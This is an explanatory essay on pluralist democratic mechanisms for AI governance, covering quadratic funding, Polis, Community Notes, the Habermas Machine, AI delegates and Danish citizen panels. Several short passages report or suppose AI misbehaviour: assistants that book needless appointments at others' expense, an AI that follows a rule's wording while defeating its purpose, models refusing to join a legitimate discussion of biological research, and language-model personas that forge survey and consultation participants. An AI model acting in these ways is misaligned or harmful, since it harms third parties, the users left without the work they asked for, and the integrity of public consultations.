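The quadratic funding formula corrects for free-riding. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a park is worth 2 cents to each of 100 neighbours. Together they gain $2, so the dollar is worth spending, but a neighbour who gives it alone gets back only 2 cents. Under quadratic funding, if all 100 have given the same amount, her next cent adds about a dollar to the park's budget. That dollar is worth 2 cents to her, so she gives the extra cent.

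As the park improves, each extra dollar adds less value. She stops giving when another dollar in the budget is worth only 1 cent to her. That dollar is then worth $1 to all 100 neighbours combined, which is when spending on the park should stop.

This result assumes that donors act independently and that the matching fund can pay the full subsidy. Real funds have fixed budgets, so organisers usually scale the subsidies down.

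### Why similar supporters count for less

Multiplying out the square shows where the subsidy comes from. The project receives all the donations, plus 2 × √(cᵢ × cⱼ) for every pair of donors i and j. If a hundred people give $1 each, they form 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, for a total subsidy of $9,900.

The pairs also make cheating easy. One person with 100 fake accounts can turn $100 into $10,000. Buterin notes that even two real people can extract an unlimited amount by colluding. If they each give $1 million to a sham project they own, the project receives $4 million and they profit by $2 million.

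Buterin's remedy reduces the subsidy for pairs of donors who often support the same things. Suppose an organiser cancels it for pairs within the same group. A hundred $1 donors from one group would then raise only $100. If 50 came from each of two unrelated groups, the 2,500 pairs with one donor from each group would still add $2 each to the $100 donated, so the project would receive $5,100.

Weyl thinks the discount makes sense even when everyone is honest. Friends and relatives already care about each other's interests, so they free-ride less, and the full subsidy would give their projects too much. He extends the principle to voting, partly because people in the same political "tribe" tend to make the same errors, so agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence.

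Another reason to give less weight to people who vote alike is the influence they have as a bloc. If 10,000 people vote independently and at random, their votes mostly cancel out, and the winning side typically leads by about 100. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together therefore has about as much influence as all 10,000. To offset this advantage, Weyl and Tang suggest giving a group of N people who vote alike only √N votes in total.

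Buterin shows how a pairwise discount could reverse the result of an election. Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, while David and Eve agree only on issue C. On that issue the first three vote yes and David and Eve vote no, so the yes side would normally win by three votes to two. Under Buterin's method, each pair of voters splits one vote among the issues on which they agree. David and Eve put their whole vote into issue C, but the three pairs among Alice, Bob and Charlie put in a total of only 11/12 of a vote, so the no side wins.

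This is reasonable if the friends all got their opinion from the same television programme, but much less so if they agree because the same factory is polluting their water. The Cumbrian hill farmers had similar experiences and losses, so a formula based only on their votes might have discounted them when they most needed a hearing. Tang replies that bridging software, which looks for agreement between opposed groups, can give extra weight to small groups because they are harder to win over. The farmers might then gain influence as a group, but only if the designer had chosen to reward small groups.

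### What plurality asks of AI

AI developers usually ask whether a system does what its user or owner wants. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at DeepMind, Tang calls this vertical alignment and argues that it isn't enough. If every patient's AI assistant books three spare appointments for its user, the clinic fills up with appointments nobody needs. Horizontal alignment means AI systems help people, and each other, to cooperate. Tang wants communities to decide what horizontal alignment requires in their own circumstances.

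Her more recent work includes the "6-Pack of Care", a set of six principles for AI developers. She bases this work on the ethics of care, particularly that of the political theorist Joan Tronto.

- **Attentiveness:** find out what people closest to a harm have noticed before choosing a goal for the system.
- **Responsibility:** make commitments that others can check, such as promising in advance to adopt a code of conduct from a public assembly if its process meets agreed standards.
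- **Competence:** train systems to win approval across groups, and audit the results.
- **Responsiveness:** let communities record harms and benefits, then turn these records into tests for new models.
- **Solidarity:** build shared systems that make cooperation easy, such as a register that links an AI agent to a real person without revealing who it is.
- **Symbiosis:** limit each AI to a particular place or purpose.

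Tang prefers care to fixed rules because AI may act thousands of times faster than people and could follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. But an AI would have to interpret what care requires, and it could get that wrong too. Her approach relies on people correcting such mistakes, which they can do only if the system acts slowly enough for them to notice. A developer that slows its system down may lose business to one that doesn't.

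In the interview *Democratization* (2026), Tang argues that communities also need control over how their models behave. She considers it a form of digital colonialism if a country owns its computers but runs models that reflect the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing.

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, gives a moral reason for sharing this control, based on rights rather than safety. She calls her theory power-sharing liberalism and sets it out in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). Allen argues that the freedom to take part in government is as basic as the private freedoms many liberals put first, such as freedom of speech and worship. She also argues that no amount of prosperity makes up for losing the freedom to take part. On this view, a company that made everyone rich with AI but kept every decision to itself would still be treating people unjustly.

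### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment, a different idea from plurality, means training AI models to reflect varied values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three forms. A model can present the range of reasonable answers to a question, take a particular perspective when a user asks for it, or match the spread of opinion in a population. Asked about assisted dying, it might describe several religious and secular views, answer as a Catholic would, or favour each position as often as people in a given country do.

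A company could use the training methods of pluralistic alignment without giving anyone else a say. It would decide which views were reasonable and could change its mind at any time. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) likewise distinguishes pluralism in a model's values or outputs from pluralism in institutions and procedures. Plurality needs the institutional kind. A community with real control over a model could use those training methods, or it could choose a model that takes a firm position.

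### Vagueness and trust in formulas

Weyl accepts that pluralism is vaguer than a principle such as majority rule. He and Tang also refuse to name a single measure of social welfare, because they expect people to discover better goals as they cooperate. That makes it hard to tell when the programme has failed. An institution could produce plenty of cooperation and still approve a dangerous model, so testing whether plurality makes AI safer requires a separate measure of harm.

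Buterin is a sympathetic critic, since he contributed to the book and endorsed it. He complains that the "Plurality vibe" combines ideas that people could accept or reject separately. For example, someone might want votes to account for social connections and still think the best art comes from a single author. He recommends treating plurality as a source of ideas that complements other political theories. This approach answers much of the charge of vagueness, because researchers can test a voting formula without deciding whether the whole philosophy is right.

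Buterin also finds that the book has no notion of some ideas being better than others, which is in tension with relying on experts. A claim that a model can't help build a weapon is either true or false, however many groups accept it. He suggests adding prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and lose money when they are wrong. These markets work best when the outcome soon becomes clear, so they are less useful for disasters that may be decades away or may never happen.

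Formulas can also hide the preferences of whoever designs them. Weyl raises this objection himself, and hopes that a few methods will turn out to work well under many different assumptions, which would leave designers less room to favour themselves. He considers legitimacy perhaps the most serious difficulty, because people may not accept a system they can't understand. Alice and her friends, for example, might not be satisfied with "11/12 of a vote" as an explanation of why three votes lost to two. Weyl answers that the US constitution must also have seemed opaque at first, and that good design can make complicated systems easy to use.

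Buterin attributes about 20 per cent of the success or failure of governance to the formal mechanism and about 80 per cent to the communication beforehand. The figures are a rule of thumb, but they suggest that a clever mechanism can't make up for a badly informed discussion.

### Who counts as a group

The discounts require someone to decide which people resemble each other. If an algorithm judged this from social media posts, people would write posts to make themselves look independent. Buterin's method avoids this by using the votes themselves, but an attacker's gains still grow with the square of the number of accounts they control. He calls the search for a better method an open research problem.

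Even perfect data wouldn't settle which differences matter. Buterin asks whether billionaires add diversity to a world of similar governments, or governments add diversity to a world of similar billionaires. He expects people's answers to depend on which of the two they already prefer. Weyl's principles call for neutral rules and for a list of groups that changes as society does. But someone has to write the rules and update the list, and groups that already have influence have the best chance of doing it.

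### Many AI systems or one

Tang proposes many limited AIs instead of a single dominant one. She compares them to *kami*, the spirits of particular places in Shinto, because a river's spirit does not want to run the forest. The systems would agree on rules for dealing with each other, and communities would solve problems at the most local level that could handle them. Siddarth and colleagues similarly argue that limited systems, closely tied to their users, are less able to pursue a badly chosen target to a disastrous extreme.

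Whether having many systems is safer than having one depends on how far a failure can spread. Suppose 50 systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of one another. If each can harm only its own fiftieth of the population, the expected harm is the same as from one system that serves everyone and has the same chance of failing, but a failure that hurts everyone at once becomes extremely unlikely. If any one of the 50 could harm everyone, perhaps by helping someone make a pandemic virus, the chance of disaster rises from 1 per cent to about 39 per cent. And if all 50 communities adapt the same underlying model, their systems may share its faults and fail together.

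In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a technology allowed small groups to cause mass destruction, preventing that destruction would require much stronger policing and global governance. Tang argues that central oversight is fragile because no ministry can monitor millions of AI agents. She wants cooperatives, charities and other organisations outside government and ordinary business to audit AI systems and test them by attacking them. These groups could find faults that a regulator misses, but they couldn't force a developer to fix them. Most of her examples concern harms such as online fraud, which she says people in Taiwan discuss instead of future extinction risk.

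Buterin raises the problem of runaway growth, in which each technological advance speeds up the next and one organisation may turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. He proposes funding public goods democratically and limiting property rights, so that whoever builds something very powerful owns only part of it. For AI, a government would have to impose those limits before the leading developer became strong enough to refuse them.

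Tang's principle of local control allows higher authorities to step in when a community can't solve a problem alone. No town can contain a pandemic virus, so the principle permits national or international control of the most dangerous AI capabilities. Plurality would therefore let communities govern most uses of AI but rely on central control for the worst risks.

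## How can software find agreement among thousands of people?

If a thousand people each spoke for two minutes, their meeting would last more than 33 hours. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among wide participation, political equality and careful deliberation, meaning that it's hard to achieve all three at once. A referendum gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require them to discuss anything. A citizens' assembly lets its members deliberate as equals but includes only a few people.

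Software is meant to ease this trilemma by collecting contributions separately and then combining them. Polis and Community Notes use bridging to rank statements by their support among people who usually disagree. AI mediators read written opinions and draft a statement the group might accept. AI delegates argue on behalf of individual people.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source website where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. More than 18,000 people used it in a Finnish consultation in 2024, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). Taiwan's government and Anthropic have also used it.

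1. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's, which gives trolls little to do.
2. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
3. A method called principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants' votes differ most. The software uses these to place each participant on a map, close to people who voted similarly.
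4. A clustering method called k-means divides the map into groups. Nobody has to declare a party or religion, because the groups come entirely from the votes.
5. The software scores each statement by its support across the groups.

To get the score, Polis calculates (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2) for each group and multiplies the results. The added numbers work like one imaginary vote for the statement and one against, so a statement with only two votes, both in favour, doesn't get a perfect score.

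Suppose Polis finds a group of 100 voters and a group of 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agrees in group of 100 | Agrees in group of 50 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98 | 25 | 82% | 99/102 × 26/52 ≈ 0.49 |
| Statement 2 | 78 | 39 | 78% | 79/102 × 40/52 ≈ 0.60 |

Statement 2 wins although fewer people agree with it. Half of the smaller group rejected statement 1, and weak support in one group lowers the whole score because of the multiplication. The group of 50 also has as much influence on the result as the group of 100.

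In *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software's developers report that it has built shared understanding, discouraged trolling and directly affected legislation. These are the developers' own claims, and affecting legislation does not necessarily improve it.

The score describes only the people who took part. If one section of the public never visits the website, it won't appear on Polis's map, and a statement that those people would hate may still rank first. A higher turnout doesn't necessarily solve this, because 18,000 volunteers may resemble a country less closely than 200 people chosen by lot.

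Votes also leave out people's reasons. Two groups might agree that "AI companies should be more careful" even though one is worried about pandemics and the other about offensive jokes. They would probably disagree as soon as someone proposed a rule.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. X then decides which notes to show everyone. Wojcik and colleagues described the original method in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the project's former name. Their software predicts each rating with this equation:

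rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

- **μ** is the general level of ratings across all users and notes.
- **iᵤ** is how generous user u is as a rater.
- **iₙ** is how helpful note n is, apart from its appeal to one viewpoint.
- **fᵤ** and **fₙ** are the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The software's only input is the ratings, which run from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful. It estimates everything else by searching for values that make its predictions fit those ratings. In the original version, X showed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40.

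Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If 90 users at +1 rate a note helpful and 10 users at −1 rate it unhelpful, its average rating is 0.9. But the equation fits these ratings exactly if fₙ is 0.5 and iₙ is only 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Shared viewpoint explains most of the note's popularity, so X doesn't show it.

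If another note averages 0.8 among users on each side, viewpoint explains none of its support. Its fₙ is 0 and its iₙ is 0.5, so X shows it. (The real software also penalises large values, particularly of iₙ, so a note needs more evidence than this example suggests.)

An accurate note can fail this test. If a politician's supporters reject every correction of his false claims, the equation treats support for those corrections as a matter of viewpoint. The original equation also gives each user only one number for viewpoint, so it may miss disagreements that don't follow the main political divide, such as one between nurses and patients.

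The notes that do pass seem to be reliable on at least one subject. In *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (2024), Allen and colleagues judged 97.5 per cent of 205 notes about covid-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. This doesn't show that the equation was responsible, since the notes it rejected may have been just as accurate.

### Forged participants

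Bridging makes some kinds of cheating harder, because an attacker who adds accounts to only one side gains little. But the attacker can join both sides. In the Polis example, suppose someone adds 20 fake accounts, making up 12 per cent of the total, that support statement 1, oppose statement 2, and otherwise vote like the smaller group. Statement 1's score rises from 0.49 to 0.62 and statement 2's falls from 0.60 to 0.43, which reverses their ranking.

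Attackers used to need people to run fake accounts convincingly, but language models can now write varied opinions and stay in character for weeks. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI respondent he built passed 99.8 per cent of the standard attention checks that surveys use to catch careless or automated answers.

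Organisers can check identities, but some people will then stay away, particularly if they distrust the government or want to criticise their employer. Inviting people by post makes forgery much harder, because an attacker can't easily create thousands of addresses. It also means that only invited people can take part.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes can only choose among sentences that someone has already written, while an AI mediator writes new ones. The best-known mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments by the machine's developers with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

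Participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and one language model used these opinions to draft 16 group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The software used the predicted rankings to choose a winner in a simulated election, and it repeated the process to produce several winning drafts.

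The participants then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of their favourite. The machine used the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants ranked those too. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. Mediators received a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's lead over these amateurs was modest, and the experiment didn't test professional mediators. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the group's opinions didn't differ significantly.

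Groups also became less divided. In one set of experiments, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't move closer together. But groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and the machine's first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, this weight rose to 36 per cent. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

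DeepMind also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions they considered nine issues, and their views shifted in a consistent direction on five. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left, such as a higher minimum wage, and the fifth was towards encouraging national pride. The model's own bias may have influenced these shifts. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction its members moved, which is some reassurance. But their measure compared each statement with the group's middle opinion, so it could have missed subtler influences, such as the model making some arguments sound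 more reasonable than others.

The assembly heard no expert evidence, and the machine doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that a dangerous model was harmless, the machine could write a clear and popular statement of that belief.

Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. On this view, a machine that searches for the most acceptable wording may hide a disagreement that people need to argue about. Using AI may also discourage people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if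 they were already sceptical of AI. An AI-run consultation about AI could therefore lose many of the people most worried about the technology.

### From five people to a thousand

The Habermas Machine's developers tested it only on small groups. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), several of them warn that maximising approval in a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". A summary of 1,000 opinions is also hard to check, because few people will read them all to see whether the summary includes opinions the model invented.

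One proposal is to work in stages. An organiser could divide 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten, and the software would find a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements from each group of ten tables, and then combine the ten results. People could inspect each stage, which is much easier than checking one summary of everything.

But a minority's concern can be lost in this process. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share a concern, and each table has one of them. If the machine leaves out points that only one person at a table raises, it will drop the concern in the first round. If the same 100 people sat together at ten tables, their concern would reach the next round. Organisers could reduce this risk by comparing the final statement with the original opinions.

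Ordinary AI summaries have similar problems. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that they tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. In his hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan describe its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood, and a summary might file these under "community impact" or drop them. When comments arrive in several languages, the software often adopts the framing of majority-language speakers.

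A mediator that predicts people's preferences can also serve some people worse than others. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English. The machine would then cast these people's votes in the simulated election for the wrong statement more often. One remedy they propose is to show people the predictions and let them correct mistakes. Weinberg recommends independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve dissent as well as human summaries do, and would bar public use of any tool that fails.

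### The Waves trial in Camden

Waves is a British project that alternates large online consultations with discussions in a small panel. The think tank Demos leads it, with funding from Google's charitable arm. Camden Council in London ran the first trial between September 2025 and March 2026, on care for adults who need help because of age, illness or disability. The trial shows how deliberation software other than the Habermas Machine performed in an ordinary public consultation.

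| Phase | Residents | Software | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,200 | Remesh, an online survey tool | Say what would matter most if they needed care, and vote on other people's answers |
| 2 | 41 | Zoom and PSi, an audio discussion tool | Hear from experts, rank priorities and propose actions |
| 3 | Over 550 | Remesh | Comment on the findings so far |
| 4 | 30 | Zoom | Agree on what to expect from residents, care workers, the council and the government |

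The software worked best for collecting ideas. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that residents submitted 2,235 priorities in the first phase, and that 59 per cent of participants had never taken part in a council decision before. But 67 per cent were women and only 29 per cent men. Entrants had a chance to win £1,000, and anyone could enter through an open link without signing in, which would have made forged entries easy to submit and hard to detect.

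The council made little use of the software's more ambitious features. Remesh can predict how people would vote on answers they haven't seen, and uses these predictions to estimate which answers have wide support. Camden didn't use those results because it had technical questions that the company hadn't resolved. Few panel members used KnowMore, a chatbot that answered questions from a set of trusted documents.

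PSi was supposed to let small groups discuss ideas without a facilitator, then vote to eliminate the least popular ones. The panel had 71 ideas to rank in 10-minute rounds, so some people may have voted on ideas they hadn't discussed. Staff still had to help run the sessions and check the AI analysis by hand. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some groups sat in silence at first, although 83 to 93 per cent of participants felt able to share their ideas. The council concluded that PSi was unsuitable for its purpose and held the final phase on Zoom.

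The panel decided that 73 per cent support would count as consensus, and its final conclusions received between 83 and 97 per cent. Some were specific enough to act on, such as a clear complaints process. Others, such as "Act Respectfully & With Kindness", would get majority support in almost any group. The panel had earlier ranked bringing more care in-house as its top action, a more definite and probably more divisive proposal, but the council considered that ranking premature. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) quotes one participant asking, "We have a wish list, but how can the wishes be fulfilled?"

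Software let Camden hear from more than a thousand residents, but 30 people reached the final agreement on video calls, with experts and facilitators. The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff costs and evaluation. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a conventional panel would have reached better conclusions for the same money.

### AI delegates

Mediators still require people to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit on their use, and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for people, so that one person could be represented in hundreds of discussions without attending them.

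A team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested this idea on AI policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). The agents are AI delegates that each represent one person. The researchers recruited 746 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and set quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political party. On AI safety topics, participants divided a budget among four priorities. For privacy, these included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data.

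Each participant tried three procedures in random order.

- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing fictional people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant, then debated with the four other agents on the participant's behalf.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget itself, also using four mock interviews with fictional people.

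On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that pluralistic agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches only one of their three satisfaction measures, a questionnaire that participants completed after each procedure, and the other two give lower percentages.

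| Measure | Agents' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the discussion | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

(The leads are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The fairness figure is the researchers' own, and rounding explains why the leads beside it give 83 per cent.)

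"Direct discussion" also meant one person debating with four machines. The experiment never put several people in a discussion together, so it doesn't show how close delegates come to an ordinary citizens' panel. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, but they hadn't tried the human discussion.

People who send an agent to debate for them have less opportunity to change their minds. Participants' own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after using an agent. The difference is small, but people can't learn much from the agents' debate if they don't follow it. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

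The researchers ran another 5,947 discussions with simulated people to see what gave an agent influence. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. People who learned this could tell their agents to use these tactics, but if everyone did, nobody would gain an advantage and the debates would become longer and less cooperative. Limiting how much each agent may say could help, though the researchers haven't tested this.

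Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents based on four rival models, and those based on Mistral Large had the least. A person's say in a decision could therefore depend on which company's agent they use. The researchers also had to discard 53 discussions because models refused to discuss biological research. Developers have good reasons for such refusals, but a company's rules can keep its customers' agents out of a debate about biological risk.

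Delegates may also bring the model's own values into the discussion. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models reflect a relatively narrow set of human values, and that agents assigned political positions drift towards the model's usual views as they debate. If a thousand delegates run on the same model, their agreement may result from the shared model rather than from agreement among the people they represent.

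An early part of the study may show this problem. Agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents in 1,000 discussions, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The simulated people were easily satisfied with the results. The researchers switched to budgets because spending more on one priority means spending less on another, which exposes disagreements.

### Agreement and safety

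A high agreement score shows that people in different groups accept a statement. This can help with safety when the question is about values, such as which harms a company should treat as unacceptable. The score can also help identify rules that people on all sides are likely to support, and that support makes the rules easier to pass and harder to repeal.

But the score doesn't show whether a rule works. If nearly everyone agreed that companies should test their models before release, Polis would give that statement a score close to 1. The statement doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop the release. People may disagree sharply about both, and a company could satisfy the statement with a test that misses the danger.

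Agreement scores are a particularly poor way to find hazards that few people know about. If officials had used Polis in Cumbria in 1986, a hill farmer might have written that the valley grass would run out within days. In a group of 100 people, perhaps ten farmers would have agreed and 90 townspeople would have passed because they didn't know. Polis counts a pass as a vote, so the statement would have scored 11/102, or about 0.11, in that group. The software would have put the warning near the bottom of the list, even though the farmer would have been right.

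Organisers can avoid this by searching the same data differently for each purpose. To choose a policy, they can look for statements with support across groups. To find hazards, they should look for specific claims from people with relevant experience, including claims that most participants skipped, and send someone to check them. They should investigate a credible report that a safeguard has failed even if every other participant skipped it.

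## What did citizen panels achieve in Denmark and Britain?

Danish citizen panels in the 1980s and 1990s may have influenced a few laws, and they gave Parliament careful advice that its members seem to have valued. Britain's "GM Nation?" debate of 2003, on genetically modified (GM) crops, drew more than a thousand times as many people as a Danish panel but had little effect on policy. Most of the evidence from both countries is about how good the advice was and whether it was used, with very little about harm.

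### The expert model

In both countries, organisers added lay people to work that experts had usually done without them. The best-known expert body was the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its staff studied questions from Congress with help from outside specialists and stakeholders, and reviewers checked each study for partisan bias before publication. Sclove reports that the OTA produced 20 to 30 assessments a year on a budget of about $31 million. The office could show that one study had helped the government save more than $500 million, enough to fund the OTA for about 16 years.

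A typical study took two years, which some members of Congress found too slow. Staff were good at estimating costs and health effects but less reliable at predicting how a technology might change social life. They consulted industry and campaigners but never developed a way to learn what ordinary people would think after hearing the evidence.

Participatory technology assessment is meant to fill that last gap. Before Congress closed the OTA in 1995, the office had helped inspire similar bodies in Europe, and some of these developed methods for involving citizens. Americans have since tried these methods mostly outside Congress, including in forums for NASA.

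### How a consensus conference works

The Danish government set up the Danish Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess and advise on new technologies. According to an undated profile by the Co-Intelligence Institute, the Board had about 12 staff, a yearly subsidy of about 13 million kroner ($1.7 million) and a formal link to Parliament's research committee. Sclove describes how the Board ran a consensus conference.

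1. **Topic:** the Board picks a disputed question that Parliament will soon face. It should be broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. A steering committee, which might include a scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and a campaigner, oversees the project.
2. **Panel:** the Board advertises in newspapers or writes to about 2,000 people at random. Volunteers send a one-page letter about themselves. From 100 to 200 replies, the Board chooses about 15 people of varied backgrounds who have no special knowledge of the topic or interest in it.
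3. **First weekend:** the panel discusses a background paper with a neutral facilitator and starts writing questions. The Board uses these to find experts, including specialists in ethics and people from stakeholder groups.
4. **Second weekend:** the panel reads more and refines its questions. The experts then prepare answers in plain language.
5. **Public forum:** over four days in the Parliament building, the experts give short talks and the panel cross-examines them in front of politicians, journalists and the public.
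6. **Report:** the panel writes 15 to 30 pages, recording what it agrees on and where it still disagrees. On the last day the experts may correct factual errors but can't comment on anything else, and the panel presents its report to the press.

This gives 15 people much more control than most consultations do. They choose the questions, and nobody can soften their conclusions. But they are not a random sample of Danes, since perhaps one person in ten or twenty replies to the letter.

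Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, distinguishes this kind of consensus from a majority vote or a negotiated deal, because participants are supposed to reach a shared understanding by deliberating. Her criteria for evaluating the format treat legitimacy separately from effectiveness and impact, so a conference could do well on legitimacy and badly on the other two.

### Genetically engineered animals

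In 1992 a Danish panel considered genetically engineered animals. It feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, and that this might eventually affect how people treated each other. It also warned that modified animals released into the wild could displace native species or pass on unwanted traits. But it saw no significant ecological danger in keeping modified cows in fenced fields, and it supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity.

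The panel could clearly distinguish between different uses of a technology. Its objection to patents was a value judgment, but its view about fenced cows was a factual claim that was no more reliable than the evidence it had heard.

Sclove says that Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology firm, reconsidered its research strategy in the early 1990s after a citizen panel criticised the design of animals to withstand industrial farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. He does not say which projects the firm dropped or started, so the practical effect is unclear.

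### Did the panels change Danish law?

Sclove credits consensus conferences in the late 1980s with influencing three decisions by the Danish Parliament.

- It limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance.
- It excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme.
- It banned the irradiation of all food except dry spices.

Sclove links these decisions to earlier conferences, so the 1992 panel can't have caused them. He also doesn't show that Parliament would have decided differently without any panels. Legislators may already have had doubts about irradiation, for example, and found that a panel agreed. Sclove advocates the method, which is another reason to look for better evidence.

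Even if the panels did cause all three decisions, it isn't clear how much safer those decisions made anyone. The case is strongest for the screening law, which protected people from losing a job or insurance over a test result. It is weaker for the irradiation ban, because irradiation kills bacteria such as salmonella, and an international committee of experts concluded in 1980 that it doesn't make food toxic at normal doses. Even if the ban reflected what Danes wanted, it may have led to a few more cases of food poisoning.

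*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) offers more systematic evidence. Joss surveyed members of the Danish Parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and reported a representative poll of the public. He concludes that participation should supplement elected institutions' own assessment of technology, not replace it. He also thinks participation is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate, so the Danish results may not hold in other countries.

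Sclove adds that the legislators Joss interviewed generally appreciated the conferences, and that several eagerly pulled reports off their office shelves, which suggests they had read them. But politicians have good reason to tell a researcher that they listen to citizens. To show that a report changed a vote, a researcher would need to know how legislators planned to vote before reading it.

The Board also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology to spread the discussion beyond the panels. By 1995 about 35 per cent of Danes had heard of consensus conferences. A European Commission study in 1991 found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their own country's biotechnology policy. This is some evidence that the discussions gave the policy legitimacy, although Danes may have trusted their government more to begin with.

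Less is recorded about what some later panels achieved. In March 1999, 14 Danish citizens spent four days on genetically modified food and called for very strict regulation instead of a ban. They also wanted more public money for research so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers, which is a sensible safety measure for almost any new technology. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) has no information about whether the government adopted any of these proposals.

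### A panel that Parliament ignored

In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) examined the Board's May 2003 conference on environmental economics, which prices environmental harms so that governments can compare them with the cost of prevention. He attended the public sessions, read the documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. He could not attend the panel's private discussions, so he had to infer from its report which experts had persuaded it.

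One dispute was about the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future loss for each year of delay. At 3 per cent, damage worth 1 million kroner in 50 years counts as about 228,000 kroner today, and at 6 per cent as only about 54,000. An analyst can therefore make a long-lasting environmental harm look minor by choosing a higher rate.

An environmental sociologist on the expert panel suggested a discount rate of zero, at which future damage counts in full. The economists' debate over her suggestion revealed how much they disagreed. The citizens mentioned the disagreement in their report and repeated some of her other points almost word for word. They accepted environmental economics as a useful tool, but only if analysts stated their uncertainties, experts from other fields helped check the work, and politicians set the goals.

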